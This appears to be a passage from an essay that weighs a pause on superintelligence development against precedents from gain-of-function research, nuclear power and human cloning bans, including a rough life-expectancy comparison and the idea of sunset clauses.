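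The gain-of-function pause was closer to a national moratorium, although it covered only federally funded research. It lasted a little over three years. An earlier voluntary pause on experiments that made bird flu more transmissible began in 2012 and was planned for 60 days, but lasted about a year. So a pause can run past its planned length and still end. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which suggests that ending a pause doesn't always end the disagreement. Withholding funding would give governments less control over AI, because private companies pay for most of the work.

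Nuclear power is the precedent that should most worry supporters of a pause. It offered large benefits, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, public fear and tighter regulation made reactors harder to build. American regulators approved no new reactor construction for 34 years, even though Congress never banned it. The accident was only part of the reason, since utilities were already cancelling orders because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

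Even a 34-year pause would sometimes be better than launching now. If safety improved by 10% a year throughout the pause, people now alive could expect about 850 years of life. Launching today would give them an expected 1,120 years if the risk were 20%, but only 700 if it were 50%.

Nuclear power never stopped everywhere, though. France and China kept building reactors, so other countries could see what they were giving up and could buy the technology if they changed their minds. A global ban on advanced AI would remove that example. On the other hand, countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. If superintelligence could cure ageing and nothing else could, people would have a much stronger reason to restart AI development.

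Of these cases, the ban on human cloning comes closest to being permanent. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed the cloning of babies, and nearly 30 years later there is no credible report that anyone has done it. Moral revulsion has helped keep the bans in place, and Bostrom fears stigma might do the same for a ban on superintelligence. But few people wanted to clone a baby, and many cloned animals died before or soon after birth. People therefore gave up little when cloning was banned, whereas they would give up a lot under a ban on superintelligence if it could do what Bostrom expects.

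In 1997, a US bioethics commission recommended that any federal ban on cloning babies expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. An AI pause could have a similar clause, so that governments would have to act to continue it rather than to end it. This would lower the chance of an accidental permanent ban, but it would do little about stigma, because a government that feared voters could keep renewing the pause. It would also make it easier for the pause to end too early. Congress never passed a federal ban on cloning, so the commission's version of the clause was never tested.
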